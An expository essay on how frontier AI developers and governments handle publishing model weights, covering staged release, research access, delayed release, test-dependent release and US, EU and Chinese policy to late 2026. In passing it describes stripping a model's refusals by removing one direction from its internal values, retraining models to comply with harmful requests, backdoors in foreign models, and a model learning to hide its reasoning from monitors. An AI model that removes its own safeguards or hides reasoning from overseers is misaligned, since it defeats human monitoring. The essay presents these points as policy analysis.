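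Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom worked on safety, published the method as a way to get systems to do what people intend, even when nobody can specify exactly what that is. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) applied the method to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a fine-tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT later that year, and ChatGPT's success brought far more money and competition into the field.

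The 2017 paper was safety research, and its method made models more obedient and less likely to produce abuse. But its largest effect was to make them much better products, which someone classifying the paper as safety research would have missed.

The race model can show how the two effects trade off. Let k be the amount of speed that a team gives up for each unit of safety, which was 1 in the original version. The leader's safety level becomes

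$$s=\min\left(1,\frac{d}{ke}\right)$$

With the lead back at 0.1 and e at 0.5, the safety level is 0.2. If a published method halves k, the level doubles to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 60%. But if the method also helps the rival catch up, cutting the lead to 0.05, the level returns to 0.2. Publishing has then not reduced the risk, whatever the researcher calls the work.

Some work is easier to classify. A better way to detect that a model is deceiving its testers makes safety work easier and does little for a competitor's product. A way to train the same model with half the compute mainly helps competitors, although safety researchers with small budgets could use it too. For mixed cases, a developer could publish the finding and leave out the settings that make it work well in a large model. The bird flu dispute shows the drawback of this approach, because the people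 who need to check or apply a result often need those details.

Withholding all capability research would also deprive safety researchers of information. Pachocki's figures describe capability, but he published them because he thinks developers can't agree on when to stop without knowing how fast they are moving. Similarly, if one developer reports that its model has learned to hide its reasoning, other developers need to know before they trust their own monitors, even if they also learn from the report that a rival's model has become more capable.

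## Arrangements between full release and secrecy

Instead of publishing a model for everyone or keeping it inside the company, a developer can release it in steps, let selected people use it, publish the weights later, or make publication depend on tests. Governments can also pay for computers that outside researchers share. People support these arrangements in order to check developers' claims, disperse resources and power, or prevent harm. An arrangement that serves one of these aims may do little for the others.

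### Staged release

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it worried that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It published the smallest of four versions and released the others in order of size:

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample text from all four versions, to help people build detectors |
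| August | 774 million | A report, and a standard agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | Its own detector and an updated report |

Each version of GPT-2 served as a trial for the next. Between releases, OpenAI staff monitored websites and forums where people had spread disinformation or organised hate movements, according to Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. The staff found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, but the people involved understood little about machine learning, and the talk had declined by mid-May. This monitoring could catch amateurs who planned in public but, as Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge, could easily miss governments and skilled criminals.

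OpenAI also worked with four research partners. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI thought the last increase was small, which made it more willing to publish the largest version. But a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists and jihadists, among others.

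OpenAI's detector recognised about 95% of the largest GPT-2 model's text, but a detector with that accuracy can still be wrong about most of the posts it flags. Suppose a website receives a million posts a day, GPT-2 wrote 1% of them, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It flags 9,500 of GPT-2's 10,000 posts, but also 49,500 posts by people, so people wrote about five in six of the flagged posts. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time.

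OpenAI published the largest model anyway, on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). It had said in August that a partner's findings or misuse of the third version could change its plan, but it had not set a threshold for either. It could therefore decide afterwards which results mattered. A staged release is a better test if the developer says beforehand what would stop the release.

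By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two master's students at Brown University went ahead. As Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explain in *OpenGPT-2*, the students had no experience with language models. They adapted the published code of Grover, a fake-news generator, and collected their own training text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Training used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They put their 1.5-billion-parameter weights online in August, so OpenAI's nine-month delay kept a model of that size from the public for only about six months.

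Frontier models now cost too much for students to copy, but rival companies can build similar ones. A developer may not have long to study its model before a rival does, and Solaiman notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

More recent plans for staged release gradually widen access to a single model, which avoids the problem that a small version may lack the dangerous abilities of a large one. Thinking Machines, a company founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, describes such a plan in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It suggests offering an API to a limited group, then to everyone, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. If the weights are published, outsiders can then check and reuse the model as freely as after an immediate release.

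### Structured access

Structured access gives people controlled use of a model or its internals without giving them the weights. An ordinary API is the simplest example. Toby Shevlane proposed structured access in 2022 as an alternative to open release. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can allow safe uses, block dangerous ones and change the rules as it learns more.

An ordinary API returns little besides text, which is not enough for some research. In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager interviewed AI researchers and found that a lack of access to models often limited the researchers' work, and that different projects needed different kinds of access. They recommended research APIs that would give each project the minimum access it required.

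A research API could let a researcher experiment on a model's internal values without having a copy of the weights that somebody might steal. In one such experiment, a researcher stops a model from refusing requests by removing one direction from those values. She could send her prompts to the developer's computers with instructions to record the values, calculate the direction and subtract it. The computers would send back the direction and the model's new answers.

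The developer could also limit how much data leaves its computers. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,560 gigabytes, so copying a model of that size at one gigabyte a day would take more than four years. The limit would be less effective against distillation. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic says Chinese companies had with Claude would fill only about 130 gigabytes, assuming 2,000 tokens per exchange and about four bytes per token.

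Research access of this kind helps outsiders check a model without exposing its weights, but it requires them to trust the developer. They cannot easily confirm which version they are testing, and the developer can see what they are working on and end their access. Z.ai would be very unlikely, for example, to let Anthropic remove GLM-5.3's refusals on Z.ai's computers and publish the results.

Casper and colleagues consider ways to give users part of a model, or a protected copy, without giving up control:

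- The developer could keep some layers on its own computers, so nobody could run the whole model without its help. In research on small models, attackers easily reconstructed small hidden parts. The two computers must also exchange data for every token, which slows the model down.
- It could encrypt the model so that a user's computer can calculate with it but never decrypt it. Current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, and Kimi K3 has tens of thousands of times as many.
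- It could lock the model to particular secure chips. Users would need specialised hardware, and small developers might not be able to afford the system.

None of these is practical for a frontier model yet.

### Who chooses the users

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted their models' strongest hacking abilities to vetted users. Anthropic ran its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

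The developers choose these users themselves. They have a good reason to start with companies whose software many people rely on, because one repair to it can protect millions. But they could also favour important customers, or researchers who are unlikely to embarrass them.

Labs that share a model with selected researchers can also set the terms of the research. Under the agreement that OpenAI drew up for GPT-2, a research partner had to report on its work every four weeks and send any paper to OpenAI 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. The partner needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. That is much better than a general veto, but OpenAI decided what counted as a safety ground. The partner also accepted unlimited liability, while OpenAI's was limited, and a small university might reasonably refuse to sign on those terms.

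Researchers who aren't given access can't repeat the experiments of those who are, so mistakes may go unnoticed for longer. They also start later, and may find that others have already published the main results. Defenders without access can lose more. For example, a hospital outside Project Glasswing had to protect its network without Mythos Preview, although attackers could threaten it as easily as they could threaten a member.

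*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral "staged release board", rather than the developer, decide who gets early access. The board could include people the developer would have overlooked, and testers would have less reason to fear losing access over an unflattering report. It would work only if the developer accepted its choices.

Özcan and colleagues would let credentialed researchers download the weights of models that are too dangerous for general release but valuable to science, much as UK Biobank gives approved scientists access to health data. Researchers could then do any experiment without asking the developer, but every copy might leak. If each recipient has an independent 1% chance of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% for four recipients, 39% for fifty and 87% for two hundred. Adding recipients improves scrutiny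 but makes a leak more likely, so approved downloads suit models whose leak would be harmful but not catastrophic. For lower-risk experiments by a wider group, Özcan and colleagues suggest sandboxes, controlled environments where researchers can use a model without getting the weights. Sandboxes need continued funding for computers and staff.

### Delayed release

A developer can also give a model to defenders first and publish the weights once they have made their repairs. Whether the delay protects people depends on how long the repairs take and how soon somebody else publishes an equally capable model. Let T be the planned delay, L the time until another developer releases an equal open-weight model, and R the time needed for repairs, all in months from the day defenders get access. Attackers can download the ability after T or L, whichever is shorter, so

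$$\text{months of exposure}=\max(0,\;R-\min(T,L))$$

AISI's estimates of the open-weight lag for hacking suggest that L could be between four and seven months:

| Repairs take | Planned delay | Equal open-weight model appears after | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 4 months | None |
| 12 months | None | 4 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 7 months | 5 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 4 months | 8 months |
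| 12 months | 24 months | 4 months | 8 months |

If repairs take three months, a three-month delay is enough. If they take 12, one developer cannot protect people fully by waiting, because attackers get another developer's model after four months. A four-month delay still cuts the exposure from 12 months to eight, but extending a delay from 12 months to 24 adds no protection.

A software company may fix a flaw within a week, while some of its customers take a year to install the fix, so a delay can protect most people and still leave the slowest exposed. Once the planned delay is longer than L, the only ways to reduce the exposure are to speed up repairs or persuade other developers to wait too. Thinking Machines warns that the stages of a release must also move quickly, or what defenders learn from one model will be out of date when the next arrives.

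The same reasoning suggests that a company could fairly safely publish the weights of a model it has withdrawn from sale once an equally capable open-weight model is available. The old weights would then add little to what attackers can do. The company would have to compare the two models' dangerous abilities and not just their average scores, because a model can be ordinary in most subjects and exceptional at hacking. Publishing the weights might also reveal methods the company still uses, so it could have commercial reasons to refuse.

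### Public computing

None of these arrangements gives researchers more chips, but governments can do that directly. In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, through which government agencies and companies offer researchers computing time and other help. A task force had proposed $2.6 billion over six years for the full version. At $2 per chip per hour, that would rent about 25,000 chips around the clock for the six years.

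Europe has a public machine of about that size. JUPITER, a supercomputer that opened at Jülich in Germany in September 2025, has roughly 24,000 Nvidia chips. By the earlier estimate, training a model like Kimi K3 takes about 5.4 million chip-hours. If JUPITER's chips worked at the speed assumed there, and did nothing else, the training would take

$$\frac{5{,}400{,}000}{24{,}000}=225\text{ hours}$$

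or a little over nine days. A public machine can therefore be big enough for one training run near the open-weight frontier. Developing a frontier model takes much more than one run, though, because most of the learning comes from trials and failures. JUPITER also serves climate scientists, physicists and many others, who would not want to give it up for months. Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year do not have to share their machines in this way.

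Studying a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. With 25,000 chips, a public programme could run about 390 copies of Kimi K3 at the deployment size Moonshot recommends. Researchers could examine the model's internal values or test its safeguards without depending on a company's API. Public computing therefore makes open weights more useful for checking and dispersal. It does not help anyone examine a closed model unless the developer cooperates, and officials still decide who gets time on the machines.

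A government can also pay developers for open-weight models. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the US government to promise payments to American developers whose open-weight models meet set standards of performance and safety. It would pay only on delivery and take no shares in the companies. Hedlin thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars, many times what the task force wanted for computing. He also wants some federal agencies to favour secure American open-weight models over closed ones, building on the Department of Energy's Genesis Open Models Initiative. The payments could reward developers for better safeguards, but if the safety standard were too weak, the government would be paying for a release that nobody could reverse.

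### Release that depends on tests

The framework that Z.ai wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI in 2026 makes publication depend on a model's risk. In it, Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even after people modify the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with precautions by the developer and the websites that host the model | Release it in stages, admit vetted users, or offer an API while it evaluates publication |
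| Red | Unacceptable, for example because the model could give serious help with a biological attack | Suspend the release |

The amount of testing a model needs depends on how it compares with closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive tests, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that equals them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only simpler tests.

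A weakness of this scale is that an open-weight model of a given ability moves from the most demanding category to the least demanding as closed models improve, although it can do as much harm as before. Simpler tests make sense only if defences have improved or equal models are already freely available. The zones partly allow for this, because Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh how well society could withstand misuse, along with what the model can do, who might misuse it and where people will use it. They offer no formula for combining these factors, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones.

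Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3, which Z.ai gave to security partners first, as an example of a staged release. They do not say which results would have stopped publication. Z.ai made that decision about its own model, then helped write the framework that cites the release as an example. If a developer discovers after publication that a model belongs in the red zone, the framework's only remedy is to ask hosting websites and defenders to limit the damage.

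Özcan and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to develop risk thresholds and testing methods with specialists in fields such as biology and chemistry, which would give outsiders more influence over the standard. A developer could present a safety case, a structured argument that supports each claim about safety with evidence. Most models might still qualify for open release, but the most capable might never qualify. This approach puts the burden of proof on the developer, which is sensible when a mistake can't be undone. But it also relies heavily on tests that, as Krueger warned, can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe.

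Thinking Machines published the weights of its model Inkling in July 2026 but held back those of the smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). The company ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. It also retrained both models to comply with harmful requests, to see what they could do without safeguards. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such a test before release.

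The retrained models were about as capable of causing harm as existing open-weight models, so Thinking Machines concluded that publication would add little risk. But that baseline rises as more capable open-weight models are released, so companies using this comparison can justify a long series of small increases in risk. The company also says it has not yet worked out what evidence would justify moving a model from one stage to the next, or what should stop a release. Unless developers settle those questions in advance, a conditional release depends heavily on the judgement of the company that wants to publish.

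The arrangements serve the three aims to different degrees:

| Arrangement | Checking claims | Dispersing resources and power | Preventing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Limited at first, good once the weights are public | Good, after a delay | Some, if the developer is willing to stop and no rival publishes first |
| API for vetted users | Only by people the developer accepts | Weak | Strong against public misuse |
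| Research access to internals | Good for approved researchers | Weak | Strong while the weights stay secure |
| Downloads for approved researchers | Very good for those researchers | Some | Weaker with every copy |
| Delayed release | Good, but late | Good, but with an older model | Strong if repairs finish before an equal model is free |
| Public computing | Good for open-weight models, little for closed ones | Good for research, limited for training frontier models | Little direct effect |
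| Release that depends on tests | Good for models that pass | Good for models that pass | As good as the tests, and only where developers apply them |

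## What governments have decided

Governments have mostly left decisions about publication to developers. As of December 2026, the United States, the European Union and China all allow companies to publish the weights of frontier models, for different reasons and under different conditions.

### American policy up to 2025

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published its report in July 2024. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restricting such models or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence of what the models could do, compare it with warning signs chosen in advance, and act if the risks grew.

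Monitoring works best when danger grows gradually. If one model is suddenly much more dangerous than its predecessors, the government may find out only after the weights are public. The NTIA's advice also depended on officials continuing to look for evidence. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues note.

In July 2025 Trump's administration published its AI Action Plan, which went further than the NTIA by encouraging open models. The plan argued that startups could build on them without depending on a closed developer, that organisations with sensitive data could run them privately, and that academics needed them for research. The administration also hoped that American open models would become standards worldwide. The plan left the decision to publish with the developer, and proposed giving startups and researchers better access to compute.

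The NTIA tolerated open models because nobody had shown that they did enough harm to justify restrictions, whereas the Action Plan supported them largely because they would benefit the United States. The Action Plan's reason applies mainly to American models, and by 2026 most of the best open-weight models were Chinese.

### The dispute of July 2026

Members of Congress were already worried about American companies' use of those models. In March the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published a paper on how China's open AI strategy "reinforces its industrial dominance". In April two House committee chairmen began an investigation by sending letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks*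 (2026).

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July made the issue more urgent. K3 shook investors' confidence in the American lead and in the billions of dollars going into data centres, according to *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of acquiring Nvidia's Blackwell chips illegally, and the administration accused the company of distilling an American model. News reports then suggested that some officials wanted to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

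The technology industry objected. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft and 23 other companies and groups published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which OpenAI and Google later signed too. Several of the original signatories invest in startups or represent them. Three days later Anthropic published the reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. News coverage often presented the two documents as opposites, but they agree on a good deal:

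| Issue | Microsoft and the other signatories | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on open weights | Against | Against |
| Unlawful distillation | Targeted legal and commercial measures | The same, with a crackdown on industrial-scale operations |
| Effect of openness on security | Helps many teams find flaws and defend themselves | May help attackers more, especially in biology |
| Safety tests | In favour of testing, with no call to make it compulsory | Compulsory before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed |
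| Other requests | More compute for startups and researchers; shared datasets and tools | No sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China |

The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". The practical effect depends on what counts as demonstrated. If people must suffer harm first, the weights will already be public, and a new rule can affect only later models. If a laboratory test is enough, the signatories' position is much closer to Amodei's. He would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities, so compulsory testing need not burden most of the people the signatories want to protect.

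Amodei worries less about misuse of open models than about an authoritarian government building stronger AI than the United States has and using it for military superiority or to repress its own people. That danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights. He suggests that the most dangerous model might be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry. Banning Airbnb from using a published Chinese model would not prevent that, so he wants to restrict chips instead.

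Each side's policy would suit its business, which is a reason to check its claims carefully. Open weights help Nvidia and Microsoft sell chips and cloud computing, and tighter export controls would reduce Nvidia's sales in China. Compulsory tests and chip controls could slow Anthropic's competitors. But commercial interest doesn't predict every position. Anthropic opposed the ban that would have removed its cheapest rivals from the American market, and OpenAI and Google signed the other letter although they earn far more from closed models than from open ones.

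Some opponents of restrictions also appeal to liberty. *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that widely available models make it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information. It says government favouritism towards one kind of model is currently a greater danger than open models, but accepts that the use of Chinese models in some infrastructure may deserve scrutiny.

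### The White House testing framework

On 2 June, before the dispute began, Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In it, he refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". The law firm Pillsbury notes that the order states that it creates no compulsory licence or permit for releasing a model.

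Trump's executive order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* says a developer may ask the government whether a model is powerful enough to be covered, then give officials access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The tests concern hacking ability. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that both the tests and the threshold for covered models are classified.

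On 4 August officials described the framework to AI companies in a private meeting. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework excluded open models and that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. During a review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the framework covered only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. The Straits Times reported that Chinese open-weight models were also exempt. The White House had still not released the framework's text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public can't check these reports against it.

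Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible approach, saying a regulatory regime would strangle development and be "obsolete 48 hours after" it was completed. He is right that fixed rules age quickly in this field, since the most capable open-weight model changed twice between June and August. But officials can update a classified set of tests without writing a new regulation, so the speed of change is a reason to keep the tests flexible, not to exclude open models from them.

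The exemption leaves out the models that most need testing before release, since nobody can withdraw them afterwards. The Russian technology article *Белый дом готовит проверки открытых ИИ-моделей до релиза* (2026) makes this point, citing a report in *Wired*. US government testers examined Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, but once a model is published, testers can only warn defenders about it.

The exemption could also affect competition. If a 30-day review delayed a closed model's release by the full 30 days and open developers kept to their schedules, a 93-day lag like Kimi K3.1 Pro's would shrink to 63 days. The real effect may be smaller, because participation is voluntary and a company can run its own tests during the review.

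The administration has considered ending the exemption. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials raised the possibility at the August meeting. A week later, *Wired* reported that the White House planned to include open models once they reached the level of Anthropic's Mythos class and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. However, on 24 November a Reuters article in *The Straits Times*, *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, still described the exemption as a win for Nvidia and its allies. A White House official told Reuters that day that strong support for open-weight models was the administration's "clear and long-standing policy".

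### Promoting American models and discouraging Chinese ones

Congress has considered a bill that favours American open models without banning foreign ones. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Legis1 lists as H.R. 10152, passed a House subcommittee on 1 September and went to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. According to its sponsor's office, in *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), the Commerce Department would identify obstacles to adopting American open models and work with companies to remove them. It would also publish assessments of leading models from "foreign adversaries", covering data security, accuracy, censorship, safeguards, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats, and compare their cost and performance with American alternatives.

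Independent comparisons would be useful to customers, who otherwise rely heavily on developers' own tests. But according to the bill's sponsor, the public risk assessments concern foreign models. An American open-weight model could have equally weak safeguards, and its origin would not matter to someone planning an attack. *GT Voice*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, criticized the bill for "blatant double standards". The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but the criticism is fair about misuse.

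A model's nationality is more relevant to other risks. Senator Tom Cotton wrote to the Commerce Secretary in July, asking for a ban on government agencies and contractors using Chinese models. He argued that such models might contain backdoors, hidden behaviour that their makers could trigger, and that audits could offer only limited assurance, according to Semafor. In the letter, Cotton was particularly worried about Cursor, whose programming tools defence contractors use, because the company built a coding agent on Kimi. Keeping a model with a backdoor out of military software would reduce the danger even if everyone else could still download it.

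Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. It told Reuters that it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, which keep its data separate, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. This addresses the fear that data will reach China, but it does not remove any hidden behaviour from the weights.

By late November the administration had not restricted Chinese models or punished their developers. According to the same Reuters report, officials were discussing whether to require companies to disclose on their websites that they used Chinese AI, which could discourage its use without a ban. The two House chairmen wanted the administration to go further and bar agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models. One government website had used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

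All these American proposals concern the use of foreign models. None would stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model of its own.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A developer is exempt from the first two duties if it publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free and open-source licence.

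The reasoning is that people can examine an open model for themselves. But lawmakers recognised that weights reveal little about training data, so open developers must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the data summary. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also deny the exemption to models whose licences restrict commercial use. Kimi K3 would probably not qualify, given Moonshot's terms for large resellers. The exemption therefore gives developers a reason to choose a licence without such restrictions.

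The exemption ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes this if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so by the earlier rule of thumb it would reach the limit with

$$D=\frac{10^{25}}{6\times1.04\times10^{11}}\approx1.6\times10^{13}$$

or about 16 trillion tokens of training data. On the 12.5 trillion tokens used for Motif 3, a model like K3 would stay below it. Compute is easy to measure before release, but it is a rough guide to danger, since distillation and better methods can produce a more capable model from the same number of calculations. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit on other grounds.

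Above the limit, open and closed developers alike must test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act does not forbid them to publish the weights. A voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code accounts for how hard it is to monitor an open-weight model after release by emphasising safeguards before release and clear warnings to the people who build on the model.

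These duties began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as the technology firm Enterprise DNA notes. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

The Act does much less about people who alter a published model. Under the guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that. The threshold therefore leaves out legitimate businesses that accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it, as well as criminals, who would ignore the duties anyway.

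Britain has no specific rule for open weights. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues expected an AI bill that year, but the UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI.

### China

China's president, Xi Jinping, told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Xi also called for "security and controllability" and for better measures against loss of control. For this reason, Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with observers who took the call for openness as a full endorsement of open weights. The phrase about open source and openness goes back to a 2017 government plan, before modern language models existed. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

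China's main rules on generative AI, issued in 2023, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that they mainly cover content, intellectual property and users' rights, and include little about testing for dangerous abilities. The rules therefore place many obligations on a company that offers a chatbot in China, but deal much less with what a foreigner might do with downloaded weights.

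Webster points out that the Chinese government could stop companies from publishing weights, so it evidently found the risk of releases such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 acceptable. He thinks it sees several benefits. Open models put Chinese technology into workflows around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also help startups attract investors and staff. American chip controls make it hard for these companies to serve many users while training new models, and publishing a model lets other people supply the computers to run it.

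Webster doubts that Beijing will end open releases once it starts to fear that dissidents will use them, though many people expect it to. Getting online in China involves several identity checks, and developers train some political restrictions into the weights. The strongest models also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, and a dissident group with that equipment would still have to reach the public through the main platforms, which the state monitors.

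He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible reason for a clampdown. British and American government testers had judged Kimi K3's offensive abilities to be well behind the best, so the Chinese government might not yet have seen a serious threat. GLM-5.3 was a stronger test of its tolerance, and Z.ai was able to publish it in August. Moonshot later released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in early December. So Chinese developers could still publish their best work, though the government could change its policy with little warning.

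### What a national rule can't reach

A government can most easily control the developers in its own country. The most capable open-weight models on Hedlin's September list were GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8, all Chinese. An American law against publishing weights would not have stopped any of these releases.

China's government has more influence than the US government over how soon new abilities become freely available, at least while Chinese companies lead in open-weight models. According to Raschka's figures for early December, if China had banned its companies from publishing weights, the best remaining open-weight model would have been up to 84 days further behind the closed ones. Under a similar US ban, attackers could still have downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro.

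The EU tries to regulate foreign developers by controlling access to its market. The AI Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, and a foreign developer of a model with systemic risk must appoint a representative there. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company with European customers has good reason to obey, but one with no staff or income in Europe could ignore a fine.

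A developer that obeys an order to withdraw a model can remove only its own copy. Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, which someone with a one-gigabit-per-second connection could download in about three and a half hours. An order issued the day after release would be too late to keep the weights from everyone who wanted them. It could still reduce casual use, because many people would not bother to look for an unofficial copy.

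A ban on using Chinese models has a similar weakness. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told CNBC that the United States could restrict what agencies and contractors use but that it was "ultimately impossible" to ban China's open-source models, according to Slashdot. Officials would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, and a company using a model several steps removed from the original might not know its origin. A disclosure rule would face the same difficulty.

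Chip controls can affect foreign developers before they train a model, which is why Anthropic favours them. But smuggling weakens the controls, and they have no effect on model weights that already exist. Amodei accepts that safety tests would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because these would endanger China too.

Governments have not reached any agreement of this kind. The declaration from the February 2025 AI summit in Paris endorsed open-source AI and had 64 signatories, but the United States and Britain did not sign it. Özcan and colleagues note that it did not address the particular problems of advanced models. An effective agreement would have to include every country whose developers are near the open-weight frontier, because a model released in one country can be downloaded anywhere.
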